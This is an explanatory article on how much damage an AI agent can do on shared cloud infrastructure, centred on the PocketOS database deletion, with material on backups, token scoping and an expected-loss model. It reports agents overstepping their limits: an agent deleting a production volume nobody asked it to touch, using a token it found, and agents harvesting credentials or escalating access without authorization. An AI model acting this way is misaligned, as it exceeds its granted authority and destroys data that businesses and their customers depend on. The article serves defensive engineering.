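# How much an AI agent can destroy on shared infrastructure, and what can be recovered

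## What blast radius means when software agents run systems

In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses (Farrant, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how far the harm from a single event like this can spread. The term is older than AI agents, but it has become more important because companies now let agents run commands on live servers, databases and cloud accounts. Much of this is shared infrastructure, meaning that several services, customers or agents depend on the same machines, accounts or networks. A mistake there can hurt people who have never dealt with the agent, such as the car rental firms that temporarily lost access to their bookings when the PocketOS database was deleted.

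### How an agent acts on infrastructure

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and running commands in a loop, with little or no human review of each step. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation that this cycle repeats until the task is complete.

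Suppose a developer asks an agent why a website has stopped loading. The model might first write a command that lists the server's recent error messages. The harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes the next command, perhaps to open a configuration file, followed by others to edit the file and restart the server. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a command. A single turn like this can contain hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's own coding agent. Harnesses can pause for a person's approval, but few people want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

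Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent that can help with anything a user can do from the command line, which includes deleting things. Running an agent in a harness does not necessarily isolate it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it. If a developer starts an agent on an ordinary laptop without such controls, the agent can open any file the developer can, including files that hold passwords.

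To act on a remote service, the agent needs a credential, commonly a token, which is a string that proves identity to the service and carries a set of permissions. (This is unrelated to the "tokens" of text that an AI model processes.) A program attaches the token to each request, and the service checks the token's permissions before performing or refusing the request. Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, offers tokens that give access to everything in a customer's account, to a single workspace, or to a single project. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the company's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, carried out the agent's deletion as it would have carried out one from an automated deployment script. The token was valid, and the API did not check the task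 behind the request.

Engineers usually keep at least two copies of a system: production, which real users depend on, and staging, where engineers test changes. Wiping production can stop a business, whereas staging may take a few hours to set up again. Yet one provider often hosts both, perhaps in one account, and the commands that act on them can look nearly identical. The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified its target, a virtual disk, by a string beginning 3d2c42fb, which didn't indicate what the disk was for. Abdelwahab observed that a person knows production and staging mean different things "even when the API treats them the same."

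How much a single request can remove also depends on which part of a service receives it. The control plane is the interface people and programs use to create, change and delete infrastructure, and the data plane handles reading and writing the data stored on it. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces both terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data and the control plane sets the rules for moving them. In cloud storage, creating a container for files is a control-plane action, and putting a file into it is a data-plane action. One bad data-plane command can empty a database table, but a control-plane deletion removes the whole disk or database, even if the sender has never opened the data on it.

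### Terraform and the state file

Engineers rarely build a large system by sending control-plane requests one at a time. They describe the servers, networks and databases they want in text files, and a tool sends the requests. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* introduces this practice, called infrastructure as code, and Terraform, the company's tool for it. A two-word Terraform command can remove an entire system, and what it removes depends on a file that the person or agent running it may not have looked at.

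That file, called the state file, lists what Terraform already manages, while the configuration, which an engineer writes, lists what should exist. The state file also pairs each entry in the configuration with a real object. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, an entry named "foo" is paired with a virtual server with the identifier i-abcd1234. Without the pairing, Terraform could not reliably identify which of an account's servers to change.

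Three commands do most of the work, and HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* sets out what each one does:

- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the real infrastructure, using the state file to match the two, and prints the changes that would bring them into line. It changes nothing.
- `terraform apply` makes a fresh plan, displays it, asks for confirmation and carries it out.
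- `terraform destroy` removes every object that the current state file lists, again after asking for confirmation. The effect is the same as deleting every entry from the configuration and then running `apply`.

Suppose a Terraform configuration defines a web server and a database. If an engineer deletes the database's entry, the state file still lists the database, so the next plan proposes to destroy it. If the engineer instead moves to a new laptop and forgets to copy the state file, Terraform has no record of either object and proposes to create both again. This is an easy mistake because Terraform keeps the state in a local file by default. HashiCorp's *State* recommends remote storage, partly because a local file can get lost. The `destroy` command terminates everything in the state and nothing outside it, as a HashiCorp tutorial explains, so the same command can remove a test server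 when run in one folder and a live database when run in another.

The confirmation step protects less when an agent runs the command. Terraform skips the step if the command includes an option to skip it, and an agent can add that option as easily as a person can. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes the command as a convenience for temporary development systems and notes that people will not typically want to destroy long-lived objects in production. But the command works the same way on both kinds of system unless an engineer has added some protection.

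### Where the term comes from

A blast radius is literally the distance within which an explosion causes damage. Engineers who run large computer systems borrowed the phrase for failures, after years of work on the underlying problem. In 2008 Amazon launched Availability Zones, each a group of data centres that shares no power supply or core network with the other zones. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), on All Things Distributed, recounts that the zones began as protection against physical faults, and that staff later used them to limit software errors too, by changing one zone at a time. Later they split some services into cells within a zone, so that a fault in one cell would affect only some of the zone's customers.

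On February 28, 2017, an Amazon employee following an established procedure meant to remove a few servers from one subsystem of S3, the company's file storage service, but entered part of the command incorrectly. The command removed a larger set of servers, which supported two other subsystems. One of these held the location of every object stored in the region, and both needed a full restart. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 were disrupted too, and for two hours the company could not update its status page, which also depended on S3. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* described dividing S3 into smaller cells as a way "to reduce blast radius", and reported a new safeguard that stops the tool from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity. No AI was involved in the outage, and the employee had legitimate access and was using an ordinary tool.

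The phrase also appears in a rule of chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system to learn how the rest responds. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* includes "Minimize Blast Radius" as a principle so that experiments harm customers no more than necessary.

Security specialists use the term for what an intruder can reach after breaking into one component. *Blast Radius* (2021), a post on DSHR's Blog, applies both uses of the term to login systems. In 2013 Stanford University discovered that attackers had taken over the server that handled authentication for its network. Its staff concluded that they could trust nothing on that network and built a complete replacement in secret. In 2020 the login systems of Microsoft and Google failed without an attack, Microsoft's for about five hours and Google's for 50 minutes, and many of the services that relied on them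 became unusable. A component that everything else relies on has a large blast radius whether it fails or is broken into.

Both senses of the term apply to agents, because an agent can err by itself and can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it processes. An agent's blast radius is everything that one mistaken or hijacked action can damage before something outside the agent stops it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets nearly the same limit, at the point where the next step would require a new authorization decision. A warning in the prompt does not count as an outside stop, because every credential still works after the model receives the warning. OpenAI separates what an agent can reach from the harm that remains possible once controls are in force, and gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies.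 If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad one unaided, but it has still read the sensitive records.

### Copies, and what they protect against

How long the damage lasts depends largely on which copies of the data exist, and the terms for copies are easy to confuse. A replica is a second running copy that the system keeps in step with the first. It protects against hardware failure. For example, AWS's report on an April 2011 outage describes how its storage system picks a new primary replica for a disk while it rebuilds the disk's mirrored copies. A replica does little against a mistaken deletion, because the system copies the deletion too.

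A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. Later changes don't affect it, so the owner can restore it after a bad edit. But the same service often stores both the snapshot and the original, and sometimes deletes them together. Jarmak warns that a snapshot controlled by the same identity as the primary data may disappear along with it. Engineers say that two things are in the same failure domain if a single fault or action can destroy both.

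A backup is any copy that an owner keeps in order to restore from it, and many backups are snapshots. An independent backup is one that survives the loss of both the original and the credentials that control the original. A copy in another city is not independent if the token that can delete the database can also delete the copy.

Soft delete keeps data recoverable without copying it. The service marks the data as deleted but waits a set time before erasing it, and the owner can restore it until then. Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools, gives users 30 days, though they can end this protection early by emptying the trash, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. When the PocketOS incident happened, Railway kept disks deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours but immediately erased those deleted through its API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)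 announced that API deletions now have the same delay.

Two measures describe how well a recovery went. The recovery point is the moment of the latest usable copy, and everything written after it is lost. In the first hours after the PocketOS deletion, the last available backup was three months old, as heise online reported in *AI agent deletes data*, so the company faced losing three months of reservations. The recovery time is how long the system takes to work again. In the S3 outage of 2017, it was four hours and 17 minutes, from the mistyped command at 9:37 in the morning to normal operation at 1:54 in the afternoon. A firm can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance if it has a complete copy from last night that takes a week to load. The loss is unrecoverable if neither the owner nor the provider has a copy that can restore the data.

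### What people disagree about

PocketOS avoided that outcome. Its founder, Jer Crane, confirmed two days after the deletion that the data was back. The remaining question, which comes up whenever an agent destroys something large, was whether to blame the permissions, the platform, the agent or the missing backup.

Some people blame the permissions. They argue that the agent could do such damage only because its credentials gave it more access than its task required, and they recommend least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Others blame the platform for letting a single request erase live data with no delay and no way to undo it. Others blame the agent's judgement, since it took a destructive step that nobody had asked for when it could have stopped to ask. Still others expect destructive mistakes to happen whatever anyone does about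 permissions, the platform or the agent's judgement, so they focus on independent backups that an agent's credentials cannot touch.

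## How damage grows with an agent's authority

All sides of that disagreement accept that an agent can destroy only what it can reach. They differ over where between the agent and the data somebody should have stopped it. It is hard to tell from a token's label everything an agent can reach with it, because one credential often gives access to others.

### Reach as a graph

Security researchers draw permissions as a graph whose points stand for agents, credentials, services and stored data. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use or change the second. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes the blast radius in such a graph as the set of resources that a user or program can reach. The survey takes this measure from earlier work, including research on how attackers move between internet-connected devices.

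An engineer can work out an agent's blast radius by listing everything the agent can use directly, then adding whatever each item gives access to, until nothing new turns up. Suppose an agent can read the files on a developer's laptop. One file holds a token for a cloud account, which contains a database and a storage area that holds the database's backups. The developer may only have asked the agent to fix a bug on the laptop, but the backups are inside its blast radius.

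*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as a set of operation-resource pairs. Reading the customer database is one pair and deleting it is another. A read can't destroy anything by itself, but it can extend the agent's authority if it reveals a password. Jarmak describes less obvious ways an agent can extend its authority. An agent without permission to delete a snapshot might take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that denies it permission, or ask a helper service that has the permission.

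Engineers easily miss routes like these. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI systems on cloud security investigations, notes that the chain can run through networks, identities and other cloud accounts, so the most important links are the least likely to appear in any single interface. It also treats underestimating reach as a worse error than overestimating it, because the asset that most needs protection then gets low priority.

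### What makes the damage larger

The damage an agent can do depends first on what its credential allows. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues in one repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The task needs only two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository open to that user. Excess permissions like these are common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities on several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. The share depends on what researchers count, though. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents,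 and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, about one in ten.

Spare permissions matter more because agents use them. In simulated tasks, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents chose powerful tools when weaker ones would have done the job, or switched to them after a temporary failure. *FORTIS* (2026) found that when a request involved several targets, models picked a tool that acts across many resources instead of using a single-target tool several times. This widens the blast radius, because one mistake with the broader tool might damage every resource it acts on.

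An agent can also pick up credentials as it works. In the coding agents that *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compared, credentials sat in configuration files and environment variables (settings that a running program can read), and every tool or sub-agent the agent started inherited them. Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) also describes it for skills, which often run with all the privileges of the program that loads them, including access to files of cloud passwords.

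OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5.6 models describes an agent that found and moved credentials without the user's authorization. The user had asked it to keep a job running on a remote machine, but the job couldn't read its cloud files. The agent searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens to the remote one and restarted the job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a similar incident, in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent had also found the token it used. An agent can therefore have much more access at the end of a task than at the start, so an engineer estimating that access has to include every credential the agent could read.

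Cascading deletion lets one request remove many things. Cloud services often arrange resources as parents and children, and deleting a parent also deletes its children. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, deleting a namespace (a named group of resources) deletes everything in it. Databases can also be set up this way, so that one short command deletes a customer's record and all of that customer's orders. These rules save people from having to find and delete the children themselves, but the command names only the parent, so an agent that checks the name carefully may still not know how much else it will delete.

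Damage also grows with the number of customers who share a resource. Many software companies keep all their customers' records in one database because it is cheaper to run. Shi and colleagues classify operations that can affect shared systems of this kind as high-risk. A mistaken deletion in a database shared by 200 dental clinics affects all 200, whereas it would affect only one if each clinic had its own database.

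People can limit the damage only if they notice it in time. If a mistaken clean-up deletes one disk every two seconds and an engineer takes five minutes to respond to the alert, 150 disks are gone by then. Speed can do harm even when each action is trivial. In December 2025, an agent built into the Doubao AI Phone reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay, two Chinese messaging and payment apps, to freeze many users' accounts. Users had asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale goods. In the reconstruction by Shi and colleagues, the agent tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds, and the apps' security systems treated it as a bot. The phone checked whether the agent had permission to tap, but not how fast it was tapping.

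Nobody has time to stop a single control-plane deletion once the service has received the request. The last chance to intervene is an approval prompt beforehand, and Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of such prompts.

An agent with access to the recovery copies can make the damage permanent. It doesn't need permission to delete a backup if it can shorten how long the service keeps backups. Jarmak would deny agents both powers.

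### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula shows how these factors combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real incidents.

Expected loss per year = m × Σ (h × v × u)

Here m is the number of mistaken destructive actions the agent takes in a year. The symbol Σ means adding up over every resource the agent can reach. For each resource, h is the chance that one mistake hits it, v is its value to the owner, and u is the chance that nobody can restore it.

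A broader token, or another token the agent finds, adds resources to the sum. Cascading deletion and speed raise h for many resources at once, extra customers raise v, and access to the backups raises u. The four views of blame concern different parts of the formula. People who blame the agent's judgement want to reduce m, and people who blame permissions want fewer resources in the sum. Independent backups reduce u, as does a platform that delays erasure. Course notes from UC Berkeley make the same distinction, explaining that least privilege doesn't make failure less probable but can reduce the expected damage.

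*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) uses a similar sum for stolen credentials. For each credential, it multiplies the chance of theft by the total importance of the services the credential leads to, then adds the results. A service that two credentials lead to is counted twice, so the sum is an upper limit. A second formula removes the double counting. Neither formula has a term for restoring data, and the paper treats its probabilities as assumptions, not estimates.

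The following example uses an invented company and assumed numbers. The company sells appointment software to 200 dental clinics. Its cloud account contains an appointments project, which has a staging and a production environment, and a separate billing project. The backups of both live databases are stored elsewhere in the same account. An agent that works on staging makes two mistaken destructive requests a year.

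| Resource | Value | Chance that one mistake hits it, if within reach | Chance that nobody can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging database | $5,000 | 50% | 20% |
| Production appointments database | $2,000,000 | 5% | 2% |
| Billing database | $1,000,000 | 1% | 2% |

If the agent's token covers only the staging environment, the expected loss is 2 × 50% × $5,000 × 20%, or $1,000 a year. A token for the whole appointments project also covers the production database, which adds 2 × 5% × $2,000,000 × 2%, or $4,000 a year.

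A token for the whole account also gives the agent access to the billing database and the backups. Suppose many of the mistakes that delete a live database now delete its backups too, so the chance of being unable to restore it rises from 2% to 50%. The production database then contributes $100,000 a year to the expected loss, and the billing database contributes $10,000.

| What the token covers | Expected loss per year | Value of everything it could destroy |
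|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Appointments project | $5,000 | $2,005,000 |
| Whole account | $111,000 | $3,005,000 |

Widening the token from staging to the project makes the worst case about 400 times larger, but the expected loss goes up fivefold because production has good backups. Widening it again to the whole account raises the worst case by about half, yet makes the expected loss 22 times larger. Nearly all of that increase comes from the account token's access to the backups. Without that access, the expected loss would be $5,400.

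In this example, sharing a database among clinics also increases the expected loss. The production database is worth $10,000 per clinic, and it adds $4,000 a year to the project token's expected loss. If each clinic had its own database, and a mistake in production destroyed only one of them, production would add $20 a year.

### When one credential controls both the data and the backup

The jump in the last row follows from a rule of probability. Let p be the chance that a company loses its live database in a given year, and q the chance that its backup is unusable. If the two are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more likely, the chance of losing both is p × q, which is 1 in 2,500 when p and q are both 2%.

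Now suppose that one credential can delete both the database and its backup, and that any mistake that deletes the database also deletes the backup. The chance of losing both is then p, or 1 in 50. The backup would still help after a disk failure, but it doesn't protect against this mistake, even if it has passed every restore test.

Many real arrangements fall in between. If c is the chance that whatever destroys the database also destroys the backup, the chance of losing both is p × (c + (1 − c) × q). Even if c is only 10%, that chance is about 1 in 420, nearly six times the figure for independent copies.

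Extra copies help only if they are independent. A second independent backup, also with a 2% chance of being unusable, would reduce the chance of losing everything to 1 in 125,000. If the shared credential can delete that backup too, and the same mistake deletes every copy, the chance stays at 1 in 50.

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, written before AI agents were in use, Baker, Shah and colleagues warned that designers of digital archives often assume copies fail independently when in practice they don't. In one of their examples, a collection of 368 disk drives at UC Berkeley, a single power cut caused 22% of all machine restarts. From their model of storage failures, they concluded that "replication without increasing independence does not help much". They also observed that a single human error can damage every copy if all the copies are under one administrative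 control. An agent that holds an administrator's credential can make the same kind of error.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only data that nobody can restore. It excludes leaks and the downtime during a successful recovery, which may be most of the harm in practice. It is also applied to one resource at a time, although some harms require a combination. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to read confidential documents and to send external email. It can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

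It also treats mistakes as random, but they tend to affect things that resemble the intended target. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Staging and production databases with nearly the same name are therefore at more risk than the 5% in the example might suggest. An attacker who hijacks the agent would probably go for whatever is most valuable, so the right-hand column of the results table is the better guide for that case.

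An agent's rate of mistakes may change with its permissions. Jarmak cites one organization's account of a year of running agents, in which overly narrow permissions left the agents reasoning from incomplete information. Cutting access could therefore raise m while shrinking the sum. Jarmak proposes setting read and write access separately, so that an agent can inspect a system without being able to change it. The formula also covers only one company at a time, so it doesn't account for many companies' agents making the same error at once.

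Averages can be misleading for a small firm. In the example, most of the account token's average loss of $111,000 a year comes from a 5% chance each year of permanently losing the $2 million production database. Losing that database could close the company.

An agent's authority determines the worst damage it can do, but the likely damage is usually much milder. Jarmak cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions. In 90.5% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted, the result was wasted effort and lost trust but no irreversible harm. The analysis counted only problems that developers visibly objected to, so it doesn't measure how often agents did damage that nobody noticed.

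Many security engineers deliberately consider the worst case. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on building reliable systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask readers to imagine the worst mistake that someone with their access could make. Shi and colleagues likewise leave likelihood out of their risk score, which is the highest of three scores for an action: how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far its effects spread. Adding harmless permissions to a dangerous one therefore doesn't raise the risk score, no matter how many there are.

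Harm therefore need not grow in proportion to the number of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting permissions, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, though they say the weights are for ranking options, not estimating loss. Even weights like these can leave out important features of a particular account. In the example, access to the billing database adds $400 a year to the expected loss as long as the backups are safe, and the ability to delete the backups adds more than $105,000.

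## The case that excess permissions are to blame

People who blame excess permissions argue that an agent's blast radius depends on the credentials it can reach, or as Jarmak puts it, "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." They argue that no instruction to the model can make it smaller, because a warning in a prompt leaves every credential working.

A limit on the credential also works against mistakes that nobody foresaw. An agent may misread its task, follow instructions planted in a web page, repeat a request that should run only once or get an identifier wrong. If the credential can't delete databases, none of these mistakes can delete one, whereas a prompt has to anticipate each mistake and the model has to obey it every time. An engineer can also test the limit by trying a forbidden deletion on a spare database. A prompt is much harder to test, because a model that heeds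 a warning in one situation may ignore it in another.

Experiments give the argument some support. Jarmak reports a study in which Zhou and colleagues planted hazards in 328 workplace tasks and ran each with 20 combinations of model and harness. In 68% of the 6,560 runs, they recorded a sign of unsafe behaviour that they had defined in advance. The agent also finished its task in nearly all of those runs, so a finished task is poor evidence of a safe run. The 68% figure doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to be risky.

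### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS has become the standard example. On April 24, 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Partway through, it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not what the system expected. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's word for a virtual disk. Leib (2026) reported Crane's account of the incident for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

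Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where people reach the company's services. Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request, and Railway's API carried it out.

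The volume held the live database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, cautions against treating such text as a confession, because a model asked to explain itself just generates something plausible. Such a mix-up would still be easy to make, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume as it exists in one environment, and the agent's request named only the volume.

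The volume's backups disappeared with it. Railway's *Backups* lists among the feature's limitations that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane complained that Railway kept the backups inside the volume. The Daily WTF doubts that and thinks Railway more likely deleted them at the same time, which would have left PocketOS in the same position. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

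Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. PocketOS loaded the old copy, so its customers could use the software again, but without the last three months of reservations and new accounts. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes how Crane spent all day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account that Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

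Cooper and Crane got in touch on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

### How long the recovery took, and what survived

Reports variously give 30 minutes, 30 hours and two days for these events. The 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane made contact on Sunday. The 30 hours ran from the deletion to Crane's post on Saturday, when the data was still missing. Computing calls this a 30-hour outage, but PocketOS was already running on its old copy when Crane wrote, so the figure is better read as a minimum for how long the company lacked current data. Computing's other figure, two days, is the recovery time, counted from the deletion. (Tom's Hardware shows Crane's announcement with Monday's date, probably because of a time difference.)

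Many accounts also say the agent destroyed every backup. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, says so and adds that the data loss was significant. Jarmak writes that the backups could not be recovered. Crane believed this on Saturday, but it turned out to be wrong.

Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups of its customers' data at another site, even if they have set up none themselves, and Leib attributes the recovery to these. Abdelwahab also wrote that the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so some of those may have survived too. Either way, the outcome fits the permissions view quite well, because a customer's token could delete the disk and hide its backups but evidently could not erase the off-site copies.

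PocketOS had no good reason to expect to get its data back. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), had reported on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. The customer asked whether Railway had any copy from before the deletion. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups.

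### What each of Railway's tokens would have allowed

The PocketOS agent's task covered one staging environment, which was its delegated scope, the part of its effective authority that the task assigned to it. Its effective authority was much larger because the token it found was the broadest kind that Railway issues.

Railway offers four levels of access. Three are account, workspace and project tokens, which customers create in its dashboard, and Railway's *Public API* describes what each can reach. The fourth uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an application's access without giving it a password. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* explains that the user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the application gets viewer, member or administrator access.

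| Level | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Yes; this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes if someone created it for production, no if for staging |
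| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user picks | Not with viewer access; otherwise it depends on the role and the projects picked |

Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. The token acts as the workspace, so it can reach projects that an administrator has hidden from ordinary members.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a more limited token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which one to pick. The Daily WTF's writer tried the process and found that each was partly right. Railway limits where a token works, depending on which page the customer uses to create it, but it offered no way to limit what the token can do there, so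 even a project token could do anything within its one environment.

PocketOS wanted the token for managing custom domains. These probably belonged to the live service, in which case the company needed a token that worked in production. The narrowest one it could have created in the dashboard would have protected its other projects and its staging environment, but could still have deleted the production volume. Choosing more carefully among Railway's tokens would therefore probably not have prevented this deletion, although keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have.

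The Daily WTF puts some of the blame on PocketOS, arguing that a company shouldn't leave a token in plain text even if it believes the token can only change web addresses. Crane replies, in effect, that Railway gave no warning when it issued the token. Both complaints are about excess permissions, but they differ over who should have removed them.

### Ways to narrow an agent's authority

The most direct remedy is a token that permits only certain operations, and some services now offer one. Supabase, which hosts databases, made such tokens generally available on October 6, 2026. According to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), the customer picks the projects a token covers and sets each capability, such as database or storage, to read or read-write. A token without write access to the database can run only queries that change nothing. Supabase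 also enforces these limits when an agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Before October, connecting an agent this way required a token with full access.

Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, went further the following month. Allam (2026), in *Custom access and saved presets for API keys*, describes keys with a separate access level for each of 15 areas, an expiry date and a list of network addresses from which the key will work. If Railway had offered limits this specific, PocketOS could have created a token that could only change domains. The agent might still have found the token and tried the deletion, but Railway would have rejected the request.

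A customer whose provider offers only broad tokens can build its own limit on what the agent does. Jarmak suggests putting a small service in front of the platform that accepts a fixed set of requests. For PocketOS, the service would hold the broad token and accept only requests to add or remove a domain. The agent could use the service but never see the token. Someone has to write and maintain the service, and it has to run where the agent can't read its files.

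Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from tokens that people leave behind. Abdelwahab described the PocketOS token as long-lived, and such a token works until someone deletes it. By contrast, Railway tells AI agents in its sign-in instructions that OAuth access tokens expire after an hour. If an engineer changes domains once a week and gets a new one-hour token each time, an agent that finds the saved token at a random moment has a 1 in 168 chance of finding one that still works. But expiry doesn't help if the agent makes its mistake within the hour, and some applications also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens.

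OpenAI recommends tying credentials to tasks. When someone gives an agent a job, the system issues a token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the job permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works on one resource for one kind of action. A sensitive step outside the original job requires a new grant. An agent fixing a staging problem would therefore have needed a new grant to delete anything in production, and a person or a policy could have denied it.

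OpenAI also recommends giving each agent a separate identity from the employee it works for. The company can then give the agent less access than the employee has, see in the logs which of them did what, and cut off the agent without locking the employee out. The easiest setup often has the agent share the employee's identity instead. For example, Railway tells agents working in a user's terminal to use its command-line tool, which runs on the user's own login. Railway also tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but an agent using the command-line tool this way has the access of whoever signed in.

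Companies also need to know which tokens exist. Until November 2026, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see it or revoke it. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators can now review all of them. The new list covers workspace tokens, so it probably wouldn't have shown PocketOS's administrators the account token that caused the trouble.

Many companies keep production in a separate account, so that no credential used for development works there. A Railway account token covers every workspace its owner belongs to, so moving the live database to a second workspace would not have helped PocketOS if the token's owner belonged to that one too. The company would have needed to create a separate login for production and keep its credentials off every machine where an agent runs. Railway also lets administrators restrict an environment so that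 ordinary members can't see its settings or logs, but in a small company the person running the agent is often an administrator.

Jarmak would make read-only access the default for every agent. In one example, an agent investigating a failed software release can read the logs, compare the running version with the intended one and check whether the service is healthy, but it can't change anything. If it concludes that the company should return to an earlier version, it submits a request that names the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy approves that one operation, and the permission expires when it is done.

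Jarmak would then test that the agent's ordinary identity cannot make the approved change, and that the temporary identity can make it but cannot make related ones, such as deleting the service. If PocketOS had run a test like this on a disk it didn't need, it would have learned that its domain token could delete a disk.

### What narrow permissions cost

An agent with too little access may do its job badly, like the ones Jarmak describes that reasoned from incomplete information. The evidence is believable but thin, since it comes from one practitioner's post, which also reported that small mistakes had large consequences where permissions were too broad. The evidence Jarmak collected includes no controlled experiment comparing narrow and broad permissions, so it's unclear how much worse an agent performs with each permission removed.

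An agent that can't read a server's logs has to guess why the server failed, and may restart or replace something that was working.

Jarmak gives the usual reply, which is to keep read access wide and write access narrow. This answers most of the objection, since the practitioner's complaint was about what agents could see. But wide read access doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. The agent at PocketOS could also have used the account token to fetch the volume's details, and there is no sign that it checked them before sending the deletion request.

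Wide read access is dangerous too. In the same incident, the agent gained the power to delete by reading a file. An agent can also reveal whatever it reads, and nobody can undo a leak. Jarmak therefore wants to limit reading as well, based on how sensitive the material is. An agent might have wide access to logs and settings but none to stored credentials. This takes some work to arrange because developers often keep passwords and settings in the same file.

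The bigger obstacle is probably convenience. Abdelwahab admitted that the easiest option at Railway led to a token with more access than the work required. Supabase now offers limited tokens, but it still creates an account-level one when a developer logs in to its command-line tool through a browser. A broad token works the first time, and its danger is invisible until something goes wrong, while a narrow token fails as soon as the task needs a permission its creator forgot. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight, where the company has no limits at all.

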